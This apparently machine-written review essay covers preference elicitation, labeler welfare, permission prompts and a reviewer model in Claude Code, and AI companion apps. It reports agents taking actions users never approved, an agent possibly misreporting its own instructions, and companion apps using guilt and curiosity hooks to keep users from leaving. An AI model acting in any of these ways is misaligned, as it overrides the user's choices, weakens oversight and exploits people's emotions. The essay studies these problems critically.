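| Identical | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The robot can't predict the answer to any of these questions, so a rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is rates them as equally good. The clear question has about a hundred times the information gain of the one with nearly identical options.

An older method called volume removal has this fault. It scores questions by how many candidate preferences they are expected to eliminate, and all three questions in the table get the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets this score. The method had worked in practice only because its search usually stopped at another question before finding a useless one.

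In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had already used the same correction for a simulated flight-shopping assistant. In their example, Alice's favorite flight is a nonstop daytime one, so watching her pick it doesn't reveal how much she dislikes overnight flights. The assistant learns this by asking her to choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one. They warn that such questions become hard when the options differ in many ways at once, and suggest letting Alice adjust the importance of one or two features instead. They tested this on simulated people, so they didn't learn whether real people would find adjusting features easier.

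Information gain also depends on the system's model of how people answer. If 90% of users say yes to "You would prefer the faster option, right?" whatever they actually prefer, both terms are about 0.47 bits and the gain is zero. But a system that wrongly assumes 95% of users answer according to their preference will calculate a gain of 0.71 bits for the same question. The rule therefore screens out leading questions only if its designer has allowed for people's tendency to agree.

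### Easier questions, and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain against volume removal with 15 people who compared movements of a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and with 12 who compared movements of a real robot. In each test, each method chose 15 questions. The researchers mixed the questions in random order, and participants didn't know which method had chosen each one.

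People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tests (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behavior the robot learned from these questions.

This is good evidence against volume removal. It is weaker evidence that information gain makes questions easy, because in simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random. The participants also rated each choice as they went, and nobody measured how tired they were by the end.

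An "About Equal" button further reduced wrong answers from simulated users. The simulations assumed that people notice a difference between two options only if it is large enough. Under that assumption, a user presses the button about 46% of the time when the options are equally good. The studies with real people didn't include the button.

In the same paper, the designer gives each question a penalty for the burden it puts on the user, and the system stops asking once every available question's penalty exceeds its information gain. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits per question. In the example above, the first clear question yields 0.71 bits. If the answer suggests speed, the robot is now 95% sure, and another question with equally clear options would yield only 0.17 bits. If the second answer agrees with the first, a third question would yield 0.01 bits, which is less than the penalty, so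 the robot stops after two.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that a question's cost could include the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. They tested the stopping rule only on simulated users. They assigned lower costs to questions whose options differed mainly in one respect, and set the overall level of the cost so that questioning ended roughly when the robot had stopped improving. The test shows that the rule can save questions once someone has supplied a cost, but it didn't measure how much a question burdens a real person.

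*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses a stricter test of whether a question is worth asking. The robot estimates how much the answer would improve its next actions, and asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. For example, a self-driving car that is very unsure which lane its passenger prefers has no reason to ask on a road with only one lane. In a driving simulator, users preferred this method's questions and driving to those of simpler methods. The designers set the threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted, so it reflected their view of how much interruption was acceptable rather than the users'.

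### Choosing questions for language models

In these experiments, a few numbers were enough to describe each robot's behavior. Language model researchers have borrowed much of the mathematics, but they mostly count the answers a method needs and pay little attention to how hard those answers are to give.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) is closest to the earlier approach. Its system, OPEN, asks people which news articles they would like to read. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science. A statistical model picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with examples. About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real articles.

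OPEN predicted these choices better than a version in which GPT-4 made up its own comparisons. People reported about the same mental demand with every method, including the open-ended questions that Li and colleagues had tested earlier. The researchers set the number of features per option to two by hand, because that number had best balanced effort and information in early trials. The selection rule contains no term for effort.

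Developers who collect data for reward models usually have a fixed budget of labels. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate how often to ask each question to limit the reward model's largest error. They prove that this error shrinks roughly in proportion to d²/n, where d is how many numbers describe each answer and n is how many questions people label. The budget counts every question equally, regardless of how long or upsetting the texts are.

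The method sets the schedule of questions before anyone answers, so a learner that follows the schedule can't rig the process by using early answers to choose later questions that suit it. However, the schedule also can't adapt if an early answer makes a later question pointless.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that standard criteria of this kind don't suit preference comparisons. They propose two alternatives, which learned from fewer labels than existing methods on real and artificial data.

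Fewer labels don't necessarily mean less work, because the most informative comparisons may take longest to judge. A formula that Liu and colleagues discuss shows why. If p is the probability that a person picks the first reply, and d now stands for the size of the difference between the replies' features, the information in the answer is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) × d²

For the same difference in features, a comparison that splits people evenly is about five times as informative as one on which 95% of them agree (0.25 against 0.0475). This formula describes how to refine an estimate that is already roughly right. The robot example, where a near tie was almost worthless, is different because the robot didn't know whether its user wanted speed or caution.

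Choosing questions by information gain should therefore produce easy questions early on and closer calls later, when only fine distinctions remain. Bıyık's simulations fit this pattern, since wrong answers fell most among the early questions. A large labeling project that has run for months is probably in the later stage, so its developer can't rely on information gain to keep the work easy.

Some methods also choose the labeler. They give labeler j a reliability βj, so that

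P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βj(rA − rB)))

If the gap between the replies is 1, a labeler with a reliability of 1 picks the better reply 73% of the time, and one with a reliability of 3 picks it 95% of the time. Sending hard questions to the second labeler produces better data. But unless the developer adds a limit, the most reliable labelers will get the hardest work, and on a project about harmful text they may also get the worst material.

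Actively selecting questions doesn't always produce the promised savings when real people answer them. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated control tasks and artificial labels that always favored the better behavior. When the researchers switched to labels from a crowd of real people, none of the active methods beat the same method with randomly selected questions. The researchers had designed their method for a single labeler, and the tasks didn't involve language. Still, a developer who expects active selection to reduce labelers' exposure should compare it with random selection using labels from real people.

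### Putting distress into the rule

The stopping rule already has a place for distress, because a designer can include anything in the cost. One version would choose a question Q and a labeler j to maximize

information gain(Q, j) − a × effort(Q, j) − b × distress(Q, j)

and would leave out any question on a topic that labeler j has ruled out. The weights a and b say how much information a minute of effort or a unit of distress is worth.

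Suppose comparing two graphic passages would yield 0.71 bits and comparing two milder ones would yield 0.45, with the same effort. Subtracting distress penalties of 0.40 and 0.05 leaves net values of 0.31 and 0.40, so the system asks about the milder passages. If the graphic comparison yielded 0.85 bits, the system would choose it instead. No amount of information can outweigh a ban, so a ban is better than a penalty for topics that a labeler has refused. A penalty is better for material that most people can tolerate in small amounts, and it should rise with what the person has already read that day.

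None of these selection methods includes such a term for distress, and none of these studies tested one on real labelers. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) criticizes the traditional assumption in active learning that every label costs the same, and reviews other methods in which the cost depends on both the question and the person. But a method can account for someone's time without considering how the work affects them.

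The nearest thing to a test is a master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), which describes a system that assigns questions according to people's past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The system reduced labeling errors, with smaller gains in the accuracy of the trained model. However, the people were simulated, and their tasks were things like recognizing handwritten digits and predicting wine quality. The system was also designed to reduce mistakes. Such a system will give tired labelers a rest if fatigue makes them careless, but it will keep sending graphic material to someone who is distressed and still accurate.

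A developer would need measurements to fill in the distress term. Glaese and colleagues surveyed raters after each task that involved a harmful topic, which links the answers closely to the material but adds a question each time. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), an earlier study by Welbl and others, surveyed people after their first 100 labels and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes. This burdens raters less but can't show which text harmed them. The study also counted each person's most negative answer, which may partly explain why its raters reported harm much more often than Glaese and colleagues' raters did.

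A system that minimizes reported distress could also learn to send the worst passages to people who rarely complain, including those afraid of losing work. A fixed limit on everyone's exposure, whatever they report, would guard against this.

### Blurring and graying images

Some employers keep the questions the same and make the material less vivid. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested this on Google moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The 76 who saw images in gray reported more positive feelings afterwards, while the 37 who saw blurred images reported fewer, apparently because the blur frustrated them. Neither change affected negative feelings. No group saw the original images throughout, so the researchers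 couldn't separate the effect of the change from anything else that differed between the two periods.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) suspected that blurring would work better if people could control it. They paid crowdworkers to sort images into sexual, graphic and safe ones, using six designs. A strong blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. When workers could sharpen the image with a slider, or reveal part of it by clicking or moving the mouse over it, accuracy and speed were about the same as with unblurred images.

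The effects on wellbeing were mixed. Of those who used the mouse-over design, 18% agreed that they "would feel emotionally drained from this work", compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. The mouse-over group also had significantly lower overall exhaustion scores. The slider significantly increased positive feelings. No design significantly changed workers' comfort or negative feelings, and clicking seemed to make the work more exhausting. Each person judged only nine images and none had done the job for a full day, so the exhaustion scores are predictions.

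A larger and more recent pair of experiments found no benefit. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images, most of them disturbing, either in their original form, in gray or slightly blurred. Anxiety and negative feelings rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever an image came back to mind. Altering the images didn't significantly reduce these intrusions either.

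People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details (3.76 out of 4), which might explain why the blur didn't protect them. In the second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves. Only 14% chose blurred images and 16% gray ones, and again these people fared no better than the rest. This comparison is less conclusive because the people who expected to be most upset may have chosen the altered images.

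Lewitzka and Takarangi blurred the images weakly enough that people could still recognize them, and didn't let anyone adjust the blur while looking. Their results therefore don't show that the mouse-over design fails, since it lets a worker decide that an image is pornographic without seeing it clearly. That design doesn't reduce accuracy and is worth offering, but no experiment has shown that it prevents lasting harm.

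Other filters also have some support. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) reports that blurring parts of an image reduced negative feelings by about 26%, and that 96% of viewers could still interpret the image, though mainly from the parts left clear. Turning an image into a colored drawing reduced negative feelings by 18%, but the original image was milder than the one used for blurring, so the two figures don't show which filter works better. For video, *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* found that a cartoon effect and mixing in pleasant clips both helped.

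Labelers who judge AI systems mostly read text, which they can't judge if it is blurred. *Awe versus Aww* tested a different method on text. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The researchers concluded that the accumulated effect of the work probably canceled most of the pictures' benefit. Moderators who had done the job for longer also had a worse experience, which is a reason to limit total exposure as well as improve the breaks.

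### Limits, rotation and filtering

Limits on labelers' exposure to harmful material are often recommended, but there is little evidence about them. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a guide to research on answering hate speech, advises that labelers work at most three hours a day, take regular breaks and meet often to discuss problems. It describes such precautions as enough to protect labelers' mental health, but the advice comes from earlier researchers, not from a trial comparing different limits. The laboratories that capped their raters' exposure didn't compare them with an uncapped group either. A cap is still sensible because people who see more harmful material tend to be more distressed, but this evidence doesn't show whether the cap should be three hours a day or one.

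Rotation also spreads exposure over more people. That helps if harm rises steeply with repeated exposure, but it could make things worse if a single passage can cause lasting distress in a vulnerable person.

Classifiers can remove material before anyone reads it. According to Lewitzka and Takarangi, AI programs already detect most content that violates platforms' rules, but each moderator still has to assess about 700 to 2,000 of the less clear-cut cases a day. Das and colleagues point out that classifiers generally need labeled examples, so somebody has to read harmful material before a filter can spare others from it. OpenAI was trying to build such a filter in its Kenya project.

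A filter can also increase the number of harmful passages each labeler reads per shift, even as it reduces the total. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 passages are harmful, and that a classifier labels 90% of the harmless passages and 60% of the harmful ones without human help. People then have to read the remaining 1,150 passages, of which only 200 are harmful. But a labeler who still reads 250 passages per shift will now see about 43 harmful ones instead of 12 or 13. For the remaining labelers to benefit, the employer has to reduce their quota as well as the workforce.

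### Letting an AI make the comparison

Developers can also have an AI model do the comparison. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request, criticizes its answer against a list of written principles, and revises it. Developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI evaluator picks the better one in each pair. Developers can use these choices instead of human labels to train the reward model, or use them to train the language model directly.

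This method removes the most upsetting task Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, which was repeatedly picking the more harmful of two replies. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, which is rarely upsetting.

AI labels have since become common for other judgments too. UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset, is a large collection of AI feedback. Liu and colleagues report that training on AI labels can match training on human labels for summaries and dialogue. But many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality, and researchers have recently been looking for ways to combine plentiful AI labels with a small number of careful human ones.

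When an AI evaluator's mistakes are common, people can measure its reliability by checking a small sample of its labels. If they check 500 labels at random and agree with 90% of them, the developer knows the true rate of agreement to within about three percentage points. Random checks are much worse at finding rare mistakes. If the evaluator fails only on a kind of request that makes up 0.2% of the data, a sample of 500 will contain about one example. Someone has to look for such cases deliberately, so developers still need red-teaming, which can distress the people who do it.

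It also matters whether an evaluator's mistakes are random. More labels will average out random errors, but if the evaluator consistently favors refusals over careful answers to medical questions, more labels will only reinforce that preference in the system. Human labelers have shared biases too, but a varied group at least disagrees visibly, so a developer can see which questions are contested. A single evaluator that applies the same reading to every case doesn't produce that disagreement.

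Critics can fairly object that AI labels move the judgment from labelers to whoever writes the principles. In ordinary RLHF, the developer already writes the instructions, but labelers interpret them thousands of times and can bring in considerations that the developer missed. With AI labels, the evaluator still has to interpret a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" when a nurse asks about lethal doses. It does so according to its training, so part of the judgment comes from the people and data that shaped it, and whoever wrote the principle may never see the case.

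Written principles have one advantage over a million separate choices because people can read and argue with them. Unlike a label, a principle also includes at least the intended reason. But this advantage is real only if the developer publishes the principles and lets outsiders test how the evaluator applies them. Otherwise, AI labels spare the human labelers but leave the public with less say.

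### Hard questions that still need a person

Asking easier questions may leave out the cases where human oversight matters most. This problem is easy to miss under the usual model of choice, in which a comparison is hard only when the two options are nearly equal in value. If that were always true, a system would lose little by skipping hard comparisons, since either option would do.

A comparison can be hard even when the options are very different. One of two long programs may contain a serious security flaw that takes an expert an hour to find. A request for help in exposing a company's crimes may involve patients' private records, so both helping and refusing could do great harm. An ordinary labeler with two minutes for either case might be right only 55% of the time. A system that correctly models the labeler's accuracy will predict that the answer carries little information and ask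 about something easier.

Taking the stakes into account, as Myers and colleagues do, corrects part of this. Suppose again that two preferences are equally likely and that acting on the wrong one destroys forty hours of work. Without asking, the expected loss is twenty hours. An answer that is right 95% of the time reduces it to two hours, and one that is right 55% of the time reduces it to eighteen. The clearer question therefore saves only nine times as many hours as the harder one (eighteen against two), although its information gain was about a hundred times as large. The harder question still saves two hours of work on average, which is well worth a few minutes of someone's time.

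A developer can also make a hard question easier to answer without changing its subject. The developer could give an expert an hour to judge the program and the tools to run it. Someone judging the request about the company could first say how serious the crimes are, then how sensitive the records are, and finally which answer is better, much as Alice adjusted one feature at a time. But whoever splits a question can leave out a consideration that would have changed the answer, so the person answering should still see the whole case and be able to reject the split.

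Bıyık and colleagues mention that a designer could make questions even easier by giving extra weight to the second term of their rule. That seems harmless for a home robot learning how its user likes the table cleared. But if a system has to learn when to refuse a dangerous request, the extra weight would remove the difficult cases from its data, and the system would later have to decide them without having asked anyone.

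## Clarifying questions and permission requests in deployed assistants

A stopping rule needs an estimate of how much each question burdens the person who answers it. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence about that burden, because they ask often and the companies that sell them record the replies. Anthropic reports that people who use its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The agent still asked for approval by default before every file write and command when Anthropic launched an alternative in March 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

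### What a 97% approval rate means

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests is slightly higher than the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article. The company calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The rate alone doesn't prove that this has happened. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The prompt's value as a safety check depends on which requests people refuse, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. If ordinary users do no better and reject 3% of requests, they would refuse 300 out of 10,000 but stop only one or two of the ten dangerous commands. Users may have good reasons for the other refusals, such as stopping a command that takes the task in the wrong direction, but the prompt would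 barely work as a safety check.

Fatigue probably explains part of the drop in the testers' detection rate over long sessions, but those who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan describes a larger piece of work while it is still easy to change course, whereas a permission request often interrupts someone mid-project to show them a single command. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, so their higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. But it is evidence against the idea that users approve whatever the agent shows them.

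Doctors have had a similar problem for longer, because medical record systems interrupt them with warnings and reminders. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also dropped as the share of repeated reminders rose. The researchers found no sign that a heavy workload alone had this effect, or that clinicians grew numb to a newly introduced alert over time. Tired doctors dismiss reminders and tired programmers approve commands because those answers get them back to work. If the comparison holds, developers should start by removing repeated and uninformative requests.

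Many users have already turned off some or all permission prompts themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts off. An agent that asks permission for every action can therefore lead users to disable its prompts entirely, including the prompt for a rare deletion they would have wanted to stop.

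### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how people's habits change as they use the agent more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

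Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that users are mostly managing the work rather than guarding against danger. 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

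Watching also fails when an interruption comes too late, such as when the agent has just deleted the only copy of a file. Irreversible actions seem to be rare, though. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, the service that lets other companies build on Claude. An agent that asked for permission only before these actions would ask once every 125 actions on average. The estimate relies on Claude's reading of each action in isolation, so a real system would miss some irreversible actions and ask needlessly about others.

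### Replacing most of the requests

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without asking. A second AI model reviews actions that could do more damage. If the reviewer blocks one, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it must involve the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

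The reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The real cases were probably harder because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager agent is usually doing something related to the task. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

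On ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. At these rates, in the earlier example of 10,000 requests with ten dangerous ones, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless commands and eight dangerous ones. If the agent passed all of these to the user, the user would see fewer than 50 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. The user would then have far more reason to read each request. These tests don't show whether people do read them more carefully, because Anthropic measured the reviewer's accuracy and not how users respond to the remaining requests.

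Results from real use are encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Teams that adopted auto mode also submitted about 25% more code changes. In both comparisons, users chose their own settings, so the groups may have differed in skill or in their work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

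### When a clarifying question is worth the interruption

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, and makes a permission request to find out whether it may go ahead. In Anthropic's data, Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval in 11%. Claude sorted these cases itself, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations.

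Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the software company Cosmic, which summarized the study, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. A sensible stopping rule would make Claude ask more often on complex tasks, since a wrong guess there wastes more work. But the figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. An agent could ask more often on hard tasks and still ask mostly about things it could have looked up.

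The large share of stops that offer a choice matters because the agent writes the options and could use them to steer the user. Anthropic's figures measure only how often such menus appear, not whether they steer users.

Research on web search provides more direct evidence about how users react. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou and colleagues (2023) gave people search tasks with clarifying questions of varying quality. Good questions improved both their results and their satisfaction. Mediocre and poor questions did enough harm that people might have been better off with none. A poor question is probably worse from an agent, because a search engine's question takes a few seconds to answer, whereas an agent's can leave a long job idle for hours if the user is away.

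Users also complain that assistants ask too little. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes Claude Code misreading instructions and starting work the user had never approved. When asked why, the agent produced what it presented as part of its own instructions: the user couldn't answer questions mid-task, and asking "Shall I…?" would block the work. This is one person's experience, and agents can misreport their instructions. Still, such an instruction would suit someone who leaves the agent running overnight but frustrate someone sitting at the keyboard. A developer could let users specify whether they are available to answer questions.

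Newer models may need less help. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A rule for when to ask questions that suited last year's model may therefore make this year's model ask too many.

### Questions that keep people talking

An unnecessary question from a coding agent has little benefit, because the user wants the job finished. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, often earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so they profit when people stay longer.

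De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply, repeating this 200 times per app. Two researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and agreed almost every time.

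The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. A companion app can let people leave politely, as Flourish does, but one example isn't enough to establish that its business model is the reason.

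Many of the manipulative replies were questions. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), and about a fifth pressed the user for an answer. The app doesn't need the answers to any of these questions.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

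| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A pretense of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| An offer to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

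All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the friendly goodbye. The offer worked best, apparently because people were curious. In a sample of conversations that continued, everyone who had received the offer asked about it or showed interest. Across all five replies, 75% of the people in that sample repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One participant reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough." The researchers found no evidence that enjoyment explained the extra time.

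A delay of 30 or 40 seconds is trivial, and the participants were paid strangers who said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. The experiment can't show what happens to a lonely person who has talked to the same character every evening for a year. They might have learned to ignore the plea or find it much harder to refuse. Regular users are also the ones likely to encounter the plea. In the researchers' data from other chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a farewell, but more than half of the longest ones did.

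The apps' owners may not have written these replies deliberately. A model that imitates a needy romantic partner could produce them without instruction, and training the model for engagement would then reinforce them. Either way, the replies would count as manipulation because they exploit the user's politeness or guilt.

These tactics may eventually hurt the companies that use them. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, with needy and coercive language having the strongest effect. The offer to say "one more thing" is more worrying because complaints are unlikely to expose it. It kept people in the conversation longest, and only 4% of those who kept talking reacted negatively, compared with 33% when the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm.

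General-purpose assistants have used milder versions of the same hook. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that a March 2026 update to a ChatGPT model reduced "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of replies, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The notes don't give a rate before or after the change. An offer of further help is often useful, and a user can ignore it, but it becomes a hook when the assistant holds back something that belonged in the answer so that the user has to ask for it.

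### The developers' own rules

Anthropic trains its general-access models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how they should behave. It says the model should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but lists checking in or asking "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. It also recommends raising concerns before a task begins rather than abandoning it midway, which fits the finding by Gulati and colleagues that missing information loses its value as work progresses.

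Its rules on manipulation are stricter. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It should not create false impressions, even with technically true statements or selective emphasis. A coding agent that described a deletion as "tidying up" to win approval would break this rule. By the document's test, Claude is probably manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out.

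Companies that build products on Claude can give it a relationship persona but can't have it manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" would almost certainly break this rule. It is less clear whether "You're leaving already?" would, since a friend might say it innocently.

The rules leave the model to judge how much ambiguity is "genuine", how many options a question should offer, and how often an app may return to a painful subject. They also describe manipulation largely in terms of the model's intent, but a leading question that Claude learned to ask in training, without anything like an intention, could shift people's answers just as much. The rules govern Claude's conduct, so they don't limit the material that Anthropic asks its labelers to compare.

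OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025, October version). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Under a revision from September 2025, agents should stay within a scope of actions and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. Agreeing on a scope at the start could replace dozens of separate permission requests, provided the user understands what it includes.

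OpenAI has said that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" while working to understand their goals and clarify uncertain details. That would rule out a question designed to sell a particular product. It is less clear whether it rules out a question designed to get a quick "yes", because finishing quickly may not count as an agenda. The October 2025 version of this guidance also discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which covers much of what the companion apps did. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026, with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight.

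Both companies acknowledge that their models may not follow these rules. Askell and colleagues promise to report where Claude's behavior departs from the document's aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target that the company trains toward and evaluates against. But a general evaluation could easily miss bad questions, because a single question usually looks harmless. The audit of companion apps suggests a better test, in which an outside researcher sends an assistant several hundred scripted farewells or vague requests and counts the pleas, teasers and needless questions in its replies. The researcher would also need a randomized experiment to find out whether the assistant's wording steers people.

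### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act have applied since February 2, 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision; it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they materially distort behavior and significant harm results or is likely. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

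The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the questions discussed here. "You would prefer the faster option, right?" might cost someone a few euros, and a companion app's plea might delay a healthy adult by 40 seconds, but neither would qualify. The case would be stronger against an app that used such pleas every night on a depressed teenager who then stopped sleeping or seeing friends, especially since, according to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time. A misleading permission request that led someone to delete a company's records might also qualify if a regulator could show that it was purposeful or deceptive and not just badly worded.

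The article doesn't address burden, and it covers distress only when a prohibited technique causes it. It therefore doesn't prohibit an honest but exhausting series of permission requests, or a clearly described labeling task that makes someone ill, although employment law may apply to the labeling task.

Experiments like De Freitas and colleagues' could provide some of the evidence for a case, because they show that a particular reply changed what people did. But they measured seconds and messages. To establish significant harm, a regulator would need to follow regular users for months and measure their sleep, spending or mental health, ideally with data only the companies hold.
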